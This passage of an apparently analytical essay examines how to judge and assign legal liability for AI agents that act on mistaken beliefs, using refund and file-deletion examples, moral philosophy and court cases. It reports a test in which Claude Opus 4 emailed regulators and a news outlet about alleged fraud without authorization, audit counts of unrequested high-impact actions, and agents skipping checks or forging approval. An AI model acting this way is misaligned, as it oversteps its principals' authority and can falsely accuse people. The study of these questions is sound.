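Mason accepts that a case like Harry's can be built against the evidence-relative standard, but she still defends the standard. She argues that Jill shouldn't gamble with drugs A and C because a serious risk of killing someone matters morally in itself, so an account of right action has to include how to deal with risk. Mason judges the act by what a reasonable person would believe in the agent's position, not by perfect rationality, and she doesn't require every agent to be able to work out the answer. This is useful for judging AI agents, because some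 models evidently fail to use information they already have, and that weakness shouldn't lower the standard.

The belief-relative standard has fewer defenders. Zimmerman objects that it would make people infallible about their duties, since they would only have to examine their own minds. Somebody with no belief about what is best would have no duties, and a person with monstrous beliefs would act rightly by following them. Similarly, an AI agent that hallucinates a billing confirmation would be right to issue the refund. If the agent at PocketOS never considered whether the volume was in production, its failure to think about customers would count in its favour.

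Judging the agent by its evidence requires deciding which evidence counts. Before the refund agent looks anything up, it has the customer's word and a tool that would open C2's record. An evaluator can leave out the contents of the unopened record and still fault the agent for not opening it, because opening it was one of the agent's options. If the evidence the agent already had made a lookup worthwhile, refunding without one was a bad decision, whatever the record contained.

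### When the careless step came earlier

W. K. Clifford's essay *The Ethics of Belief* (1877) begins with a shipowner who is about to send an old ship full of emigrants to sea. He doubts that it is safe, but he talks himself out of his doubts instead of paying for an inspection. By the time the ship sails, he sincerely believes it is sound. It sinks, and he collects the insurance. Clifford holds him responsible for the deaths because he had no right to that belief on the evidence he had. Clifford insists that the owner would be just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely.

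Holly Smith's *Culpable Ignorance* (1983) divides such cases into two acts. In one example, a doctor who hasn't kept up with the medical journals gives a premature baby too much oxygen and damages its eyes. Smith calls his failure to read a "benighting act", because it left him ignorant, and the treatment an "unwitting wrongful act". On one view, he is to blame for the treatment because he is to blame for not reading. On another, he is to blame only for not reading, so he is no more to blame than an equally lazy colleague who never treated such a baby.

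For an AI agent, the benighting act may come a few seconds or several weeks before the harm. If the refund agent skips a lookup and pays at once, the act and the harm are practically the same step. But suppose one session records in a memory file that C2 is a duplicate, when the customer had only said so, and a later session issues the refund because of the note. The later session may have had little reason to doubt it. Adding a warning to the refund tool would then not address the original mistake, which was recording the customer's claim as a fact.

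Zimmerman believes ignorance is an excuse far more often than people suppose. In his view, people are to blame only if they believed they were doing wrong, or if their ignorance traces back to something they did while believing it was wrong. Someone who forgot to check, or never thought to, will often escape blame. He also recognises the opposite case, an "accuse", in which someone is responsible without having done anything wrong. An agent that forges an approval for a deletion the user in fact wanted might be an example, if a model can be responsible for anything.

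Tracing can also lead from the agent to a person. The refund agent may not have represented skipping the lookup as wrong, but its developer may have given it the refund tool after reading test results that showed it often skips lookups. In that case, the developer knowingly took a risk with the shop's money.

### Acting only on what the agent knows

In *Knowledge and Action* (2008), John Hawthorne and Jason Stanley argue for the stricter rule that people should treat a claim as a reason for acting only if they know it. Knowledge is more than true belief, so the rule explains what is wrong with a lucky refund. The agent is right that C2 is a duplicate but doesn't know it, because it has only taken the customer's word.

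The rule also applies to the agent that opened a record containing the wrong order number. Nobody can know something false, so this agent acted on a premise it did not know. Hawthorne and Stanley would say that it broke the rule but had a good excuse. That verdict is reasonable for a person, but it makes the rule less useful for testing agents, because a misleading record looks the same to the agent as an accurate one.

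Another objection is that knowledge sometimes isn't enough. Jessica Brown, in *Knowledge and Practical Reason* (2008), describes a surgeon who examined a patient in the morning and knows which kidney to remove. She still consults the notes before operating, and she would be wrong not to, because removing the healthy kidney would be a disaster. For a trivial action, knowledge can seem too strict a requirement. An agent that is 98% sure a $2 folder is unused should delete it without paying for the check. Hawthorne and Stanley can reply that the agent knows the probability and can act on that. This helps, but whether to check then depends on the probability and the stakes, as in the earlier calculations.

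### Four refunds and the problem of luck

The four versions of the C2 refund show where the standards give different verdicts. The table assumes that in every version the agent sincerely believes C2 is a duplicate, and that a lookup was worth doing.

| What happened | By its belief | By its evidence | By the facts | Did it know? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Checked, and C2 is a duplicate** | Right | Right | Right | Yes |
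| **Checked, but the record was wrong** | Right | Right | Wrong | No |
| **Didn't check, and C2 is a duplicate** | Right | Wrong | Right | No |
| **Didn't check, and C2 was valid** | Right | Wrong | Wrong | No |

The belief-relative standard gives the same answer every time, so we can't use it to distinguish a careful agent from a careless one. The evidence-relative and fact-relative standards give opposite answers in the middle two rows. Zimmerman describes a medical version of the lucky refund, in which a doctor throws a cloth over the drugs, reaches underneath and happens to pull out the best one for her patient. Few people would want her as their doctor, even though she picked the best treatment.

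Philosophers call the difference between the last two rows moral luck, a term that Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel introduced in the 1970s. Nagel's examples include equally careless drivers, one of whom kills a child who happens to run into the road. Most people blame that driver more, although he had no more control than the others over where the child was.

When one careless driver hits someone and another doesn't, it is always possible that the first was a little more careless. Researchers can remove that doubt with AI agents by running the same model with the same instructions on two folders that look identical from the outside, and comparing runs in which it issues the same delete command. If one folder holds temporary files and the other holds the only copy of last year's invoices, the agent is equally careless in both runs but does damage in only one. It would therefore make no sense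 to retrain the model because of one run and not the other.

The difference in outcome still matters for other purposes, since only the company that lost its invoices needs help and perhaps compensation. But both runs are equally good evidence of what the model will do next time.

### A formula for blame

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) turns some of these ideas into mathematics. It measures an agent's blame for a bad result by how much another available act would have lowered the probability of that result, with a discount if the other act would have cost more. For an act *a*, an alternative *a′* and costs *c*, the degree of blame is

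max over *a′* of [P(harm if *a*) − P(harm if *a′*)] × [*N* − (*c*(*a′*) − *c*(*a*))] / *N*

Either difference counts as zero if it is negative. The larger the number *N*, the less cost excuses the agent.

The probabilities come from an "epistemic state", which includes the situations someone considers possible and how likely each is. The result depends heavily on whose state the evaluator uses. Suppose 20% of the charges that customers report as duplicates are valid, but the agent puts the figure at 1%. It refunds C2 without a lookup that would have cost 10 cents and shown whether the charge was valid. With *N* set at $10, the discount for cost is 1%.

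| Whose probabilities | Chance that C2 is valid | Degree of blame for refunding a valid charge |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent's own** | 1% | 0.0099 |
| **Those the evidence supports** | 20% | 0.198 |
| **Those of someone who knows that C2 is valid** | 100% | 0.99 |

The same formula can therefore give a belief-relative, an evidence-relative or a fact-relative answer, so it doesn't settle which standard is correct. The problem with using the agent's own probabilities is that, under it, an overconfident agent gets less blame than a well-calibrated one for the same act, and an agent that is completely certain gets none. The shop's records of how often such claims turn out to be false are a better source of probabilities for evaluating a refund agent.

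The cost of checking also affects the answer, as it should. If the only available check were a $4 review by an employee, the evidence-relative figure would fall from 0.198 to 0.12.

### An agent that reports a fraud

The choice of standard matters more when an agent's mistake would harm an innocent person. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes a test in which the model worked as an assistant at a simulated drug company. Its instructions were to act boldly in service of its values and follow its conscience. In response to a simple question, it looked through the company's files and concluded that executives were about to falsify clinical trial results.

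Before the user could step in, the model emailed two government offices and copied in a financial regulator and a news organisation. It alleged that the company would report 87 serious adverse events instead of 142 and destroy the original data on 14 November. In this scenario the fraud was real. Anthropic says such reporting is perhaps appropriate in principle, but warns it could misfire if an agent has "incomplete or misleading information" and a prompt that encourages initiative.

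Suppose a real company had left out the 55 missing events because they were duplicate entries, and had explained this in a file that the agent couldn't open. The agent's email would then have falsely accused people of a serious crime. Sending it would be wrong judged by the facts, but right judged by what the agent believed. If we judge the agent by its evidence, the answer depends on how strongly the memos and minutes pointed to fraud, and on what else the agent could have done.

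The agent could instead have asked the user or the company's compliance staff about the missing events. Like drug B, asking may never be the best option given the facts, because it could warn the people responsible if the fraud is real and wastes some time if it isn't. But it lowers the risk of a false accusation without leaving patients unprotected. A deadline limits how long an agent can wait for an answer, but it seldom prevents the agent from asking one question.

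Evidence from one company's files can also look stronger than it is. For example, agents might read the records of 100,000 companies, of which 100 are committing fraud. If the agents recognise 90% of the frauds and mistakenly see fraud in 1% of the honest companies, they will send 90 correct reports and 999 false ones. Each report might seem well supported to the agent that wrote it, but only about 8% of them would be true.

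Anthropic's test doesn't show how often agents make false reports, because the fraud in it was real and the instructions encouraged bold action. A classifier searched 414 transcripts from automated audits and found 58 cases in which Opus 4 took surprising high-impact actions that nobody had directly requested, compared with 36 to 45 for three other Claude models. Those cases include actions other than reporting.

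Later research suggests that small changes in the setting can strongly affect whether an agent reports misconduct. In *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?*, Agrawal, Xiao and colleagues (2025) gave agents staged evidence of misconduct and measured how often they reported it outside the conversation without being asked. The rates varied widely between model families. Telling an agent to act morally raised them substantially, while giving it a harder task, or more tools and a detailed workflow, lowered them. None of these changes altered the strength of the evidence, so they would not have affected an agent that responded only to the evidence.

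In its 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to basically rule out, at least for now, reporting people to outsiders without authorization. Its reasons are that Claude's judgment isn't good enough yet, that mistakes could be very harmful, and that society has no established way of handling such reports. The rule will sometimes keep Claude from reporting a real fraud to outsiders. Anthropic is judging the policy by how it would work across all the cases Claude might meet, which is an evidence-relative judgment about the model.

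### Choosing a standard for the purpose

Much of the disagreement becomes easier to handle when an evaluator says what the judgment is for.

| Purpose | Most useful standard |
|---|---|
| **Measuring harm** | The facts. A mistaken refund costs the shop $49.99 however good the agent's reasons were. |
| **Assessing the decision** | The evidence the agent had, including what it indicated about the value of checking. |
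| **Blaming someone** | What they believed, and whether they were careless in coming to believe it. |
| **Deciding what to train** | The evidence, with the facts as a test of whether the sources are reliable. |

The wrong choice would do the most damage in training. A reward for good outcomes with no penalty for bad ones encourages agents to guess, as similar scoring does on tests. Rewarding an agent for acting on its stated beliefs would be worse, because the agent could earn the reward by stating whatever belief suited the action. Rewarding it for acting on its evidence avoids both problems, but someone has to list the facts each action requires, as Lin and colleagues did for SafeActBench.

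Developers still need to know whether the agent's decisions were correct. If refunds that the agent checked carefully keep turning out to be wrong, the billing records are probably unreliable, and developers would miss this if they judged each decision only by the evidence the agent had.

A more basic objection is that none of this applies to language models, because they have no beliefs and nobody can sensibly blame them. Graham ties blame to guilt, resentment and indignation, and it is doubtful that a model can feel guilt or deserve resentment. If the objection is correct, one row of the table does not apply to the model, though people may still be to blame for how they built or used it.

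A standard is still necessary, because anyone who scores a test has to decide whether a refund that was correct only by luck passes, and anyone who trains a model has to decide whether to reward it. The evidence-relative standard also depends least on whether models have minds. To apply it to the refund in C2, an evaluator needs to know which records the agent could open, which ones it opened before it paid, and what they contained, all of which can be in the log.

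## What the law looks at when an agent acts on a mistake

Courts also have to choose between belief, evidence and fact, depending on the kind of case. Criminal courts usually ask what the accused believed. In negligence cases, judges ask what a careful person would have done. Under strict liability, the defendant pays regardless of what anyone believed. But nobody can sue or prosecute an AI agent, so courts consider the beliefs and care of the people behind it.

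### Belief, care and fact

A person who takes someone else's jacket from a cloakroom, thinking it is their own, isn't a thief, because theft requires an intention to take another person's property. Lawyers call this a mistake of fact. In *Morissette v. United States* (1952), a man collected old bomb casings from an Air Force range and sold them as scrap, thinking the Air Force had abandoned them. The Supreme Court overturned his theft conviction because the trial judge had kept the jury from considering what he believed.

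How much a mistake helps depends on the mental state that the offence requires. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, list the four levels in the Model Penal Code, an influential American template for criminal law. For a person who deletes a folder, they would work roughly like this:

- **Purpose.** She wants to destroy someone else's files.
- **Knowledge.** She is practically certain that the folder holds someone else's files.
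- **Recklessness.** She knows there is a serious risk that it does, and deletes it anyway.
- **Negligence.** She overlooks a serious risk that a reasonable person would have noticed.

If she sincerely believes that the folder is empty and sees no risk, she is at most negligent, and negligence is seldom enough for a crime against property.

In a civil claim for negligence, a sincere belief is no defence. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, explain that everyone must take reasonable care, whatever they knew or intended. The American judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947 that people should take a precaution if it costs less than the probability of the loss multiplied by its size. This is essentially the earlier rule for when an agent should check, so deleting the $1,000 folder without the 10-cent check would be negligent. Real cases rarely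 have such exact numbers.

Under strict liability, the defendant pays even if everyone took care. *Just Strict Liability* argues that such rules could help manage the growing number of injuries caused by algorithms. Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, prefers negligence for the general-purpose models that agents run on, partly because negligence gives more weight to the benefits a risky activity brings to others. Under strict liability, a company would still have a reason to use checks, because they could prevent mistaken deletions that it would otherwise have to pay for.

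### Why the agent's own belief doesn't count

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body that publishes non-binding statements on technology and English law, starts from the premise that AI has no legal personality. The law firm Pinsent Masons explains that an AI system therefore can't itself be liable.

Companies don't have a human mind either, so the lack of one isn't the only obstacle with AI agents. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes a paper by Shruti Rajagopalan on the long history of non-human legal persons, including corporations, Hindu idols and rivers. They have always acted through human officeholders, whom courts can question, prosecute and replace. An AI agent has no legal status, and sometimes no identifiable person is responsible for it.

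Courts therefore have to look at the developer who trained the agent, the business that deployed it, or the user who gave it the task, and it may be that none of them expected the particular mistake. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out that an agent can make hundreds of decisions after one prompt, which makes it hard to show that the user could have foreseen the harm. Foreseeability should become easier to show as the risks become better known. After the publicly reported deletions of 2025 and 2026, a company that gives an agent full access to its customers' data can hardly call a mistaken deletion unforeseeable.

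### Trades at 250 times the market price

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal had to decide whose knowledge counts when software makes a contract. The dispute began with a chain of errors at Quoine, which ran a cryptocurrency exchange:

1. On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but failed to update the program that placed most of the exchange's standing offers to buy and sell. The program lost access to outside prices and stopped placing new offers to trade ether for bitcoin.
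2. By 19 April, few offers were left. The exchange's software concluded that two customers who had borrowed ether might not be able to repay it, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.
3. The best remaining offers came from B2C2, a trading firm. Its software used a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether when the exchange showed too few offers to calculate a price. The market price was about 0.04.

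The two customers paid about 3,093 bitcoin in 13 trades for ether worth about 12 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the trades were invalid because the customers had made a mistake and B2C2 knew or should have known it.

No one at B2C2 knew of the trades when they happened, so the majority looked at what the programmer, B2C2 director Maxime Boonen, knew when he set the fallback price. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone acting by mistake would accept that price, and whether he meant to exploit such a mistake. They also considered anything he or B2C2 learned later, up to the time of the trades.

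Boonen had chosen the price mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. He thought trades at that price were unlikely, and he didn't know about Quoine's password problem. The majority found that he neither knew of a mistake nor had reason to know of one. It also held that the customers' mistake was about the circumstances of the trades, not their terms, because they had wrongly assumed that the exchange would work properly. Quoine had therefore broken its contract with B2C2 by cancelling the trades.

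One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He thought anyone who saw the trades would immediately have recognised a fundamental error. Boonen had emailed Quoine the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance would have asked what a person in Boonen's position would have believed if he had known the circumstances, and would have let Quoine undo the trades.

The majority's approach is harder to apply to a language model. B2C2's software was deterministic (it always gave the same output for the same input), so Boonen's reasons for writing the code explained the price. If a shop's AI agent agrees to an absurd price, probably nobody chose that price in advance. A court may get more useful evidence from what people learn while the agent is running. If the shop's staff see in the logs that the agent keeps exploiting a supplier's pricing error and leave it running, a court could use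 their knowledge against the shop.

### A chatbot's wrong answer about a refund

A company can also be liable when its software misinforms a customer, as Air Canada was in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Jake Moffatt needed to fly to Toronto after a grandmother's death in November 2022. The airline's chatbot said that customers who had already travelled could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But a page linked in the chatbot's answer explained that Air Canada didn't allow claims after travel, and the airline refused to give Moffatt the refund.

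The case went to the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia. To win, Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that it carelessly gave misleading information, and that relying on this information was reasonable and caused a loss. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information its chatbot provided. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was just part of the airline's website.

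The tribunal found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the website against another. It awarded $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

The tribunal reached this result without considering what the chatbot believed or how it worked. Its decision doesn't bind other courts, and Air Canada provided little evidence. A company that could show it had tested its chatbot carefully might have a better defence, although it still couldn't treat the chatbot as a separate party responsible for its own actions.

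### Laws, rulings and contracts since 2025

California has since written a similar principle into law. Section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The rule took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. Defendants can still dispute whether the AI caused the harm and whether they could have foreseen it, so the rule doesn't make them automatically liable.

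In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published its final statement on AI harms. According to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*, the statement concludes that businesses can't escape responsibility just because a chatbot produced the false information, but that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for downstream harms they couldn't have foreseen. 4 Pump Court's *The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) notes that the statement is a prediction of how judges would rule in an area where few cases had reached the courts.

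Gervais and Nay cite *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a 2025 federal case in Florida, as a sign that American judges have begun to examine AI systems as designed products. The case concerns a chatbot and a user's death, so it offers only indirect guidance on an agent that deletes files or moves money.

Contracts can settle in advance who bears the cost of a mistake. Under Quoine's terms, a completed trade was irreversible. Quoine had warned in a separate notice on its website that it might cancel trades made at an "aberrant value", but the courts held that this notice didn't give it the right to cancel. A company that wants to reverse its software's mistakes should therefore put that right in the contract itself.

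*Acting with AI* (2026) suggests that a user who signs an informed and specific waiver could bear more of the loss. But it argues that a single permission prompt during setup has little effect when the agent then acts on its own for a long time.

### Holding AI to objective standards

Ayres and Balkin want courts to avoid asking what an AI system intended. They argue that it has no intentions in the human sense, so a rule that depends on intention could let companies escape liability by using AI. They suggest that courts could instead presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Courts could also require the people who design, maintain and use the program to take reasonable care, even where a human would be liable only for acting knowingly or recklessly.

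This would sometimes make the rule for AI stricter than the rule for people. A public figure who sues a human writer for defamation in the United States must show that the writer knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored that possibility. Ayres and Balkin explain that this standard keeps people from being afraid to speak, a protection software doesn't need. If a model's output includes an invented crime, they would ask whether the developer designed and tested the model with reasonable care. They think a person who publishes the claim should check it first, though this duty could weaken if hallucinations became rare enough.

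They also argue that a company shouldn't owe a lower duty of care because it replaced a person with an AI agent. If a careful employee would open a folder before deleting it, the company should make sure its agent does too.

Gervais and Nay criticise this approach as "metaphysical denial". They argue that the law can find intent without finding a mind. Courts judge whether someone agreed to a contract by their words and conduct, and they convict corporations of crimes. An AI agent's behaviour could therefore count as intentional for a particular legal purpose, with a person or company bearing the consequences. The criticism is only partly fair, because Ayres and Balkin also propose attributing intentions to AI. They differ from Gervais and Nay more on how to describe the agent than on who should pay.

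*Acting with AI* raises the more practical objection that most judges and juries are unlikely to have the expertise to decide whether an AI system's output was reasonable. It proposes asking instead whether the system was built to confirm important actions with the user and keep adequate logs. A court could answer that more easily, but a confirmation prompt can still repeat the agent's false belief, and users often approve prompts without reading them.

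### The European Union's new rules on defective products

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects and explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on the customer's computer or online. It covers products that companies place on the market after 8 December 2026, a date corrected by the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026). Older products stay under the previous directive, but an update that substantially changes an AI system can bring it under the new rules.

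The directive covers the destruction or corruption of data, including the cost of recovery. But only people can claim, not companies, and the data must not be used for professional purposes. So even in Europe, the directive wouldn't have covered PocketOS's customer records or William Baude's lecture notes. It also doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as a mistaken refund. If the owner can restore the data from a backup at no cost, there may be no loss to compensate.

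A product is defective if it isn't as safe as the public is entitled to expect. Liability is strict, so what the manufacturer believed doesn't matter, and a manufacturer that designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The claimant still has to prove a defect, so the manufacturer isn't liable for every mistake.

Manufacturers have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict it. A developer would struggle to use this defence for an agent that deletes files without checking first, since researchers have published many tests showing that agents skip checks. Manufacturers can't use a contract to exclude their liability to the injured person.

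### One deletion under each rule

Suppose a woman in the EU takes her laptop to a repair shop to free up disk space. The shop uses an AI agent that a software company released after 8 December 2026. The agent finds a folder called "old_exports", assumes from the name that it holds temporary files, and permanently deletes it without opening it. The folder held the only copies of her family photos, and recovering them costs €1,500.

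| Rule | Who would probably be liable | Facts about checking that would matter |
|---|---|---|
| **Criminal damage** | Nobody | Whether someone at the shop or the software company knew the agent might delete customers' files and let it go ahead |
| **Negligence** | The shop, and perhaps the software company | What opening the folder or making a backup would have cost, and how often the agent had made similar mistakes |
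| **Ayres and Balkin's proposal** | The shop, and perhaps the software company | Whether a careful human technician would have opened the folder |
| **EU directive** | The software company, if the agent was defective | Whether the public can expect such an agent to look inside a folder or ask before deleting it |
| **Strict liability for anyone who uses an agent** | The shop | None |

*Quoine* and *Moffatt* would matter only if there were additional facts. If the agent had also agreed to buy recovery software at an absurd price, a court might ask, as in *Quoine*, whether the people behind the seller's software knew that only a mistaken buyer would accept that price. If the agent had told the customer that her photos were backed up, and she had therefore not copied them herself, she could use the reasoning in *Moffatt* in a claim against the shop.

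Under the directive, the shop's failure to make a backup wouldn't reduce what the software company owes her, although her own carelessness could. If the folder had held her business invoices instead of family photos, the directive wouldn't cover the lost data, and she would need to rely on a negligence claim or her contract with the shop.

Suppose instead the agent had opened the folder and found a note, apparently written by her, saying that everything in it was a spare copy. The shop would then have a good defence to a negligence claim, and she would find it harder to show that the agent was defective. The log could show which version is true. If her claim is plausible and the software company refuses a court's order to disclose the log, the court must presume the agent was defective unless the company proves otherwise.
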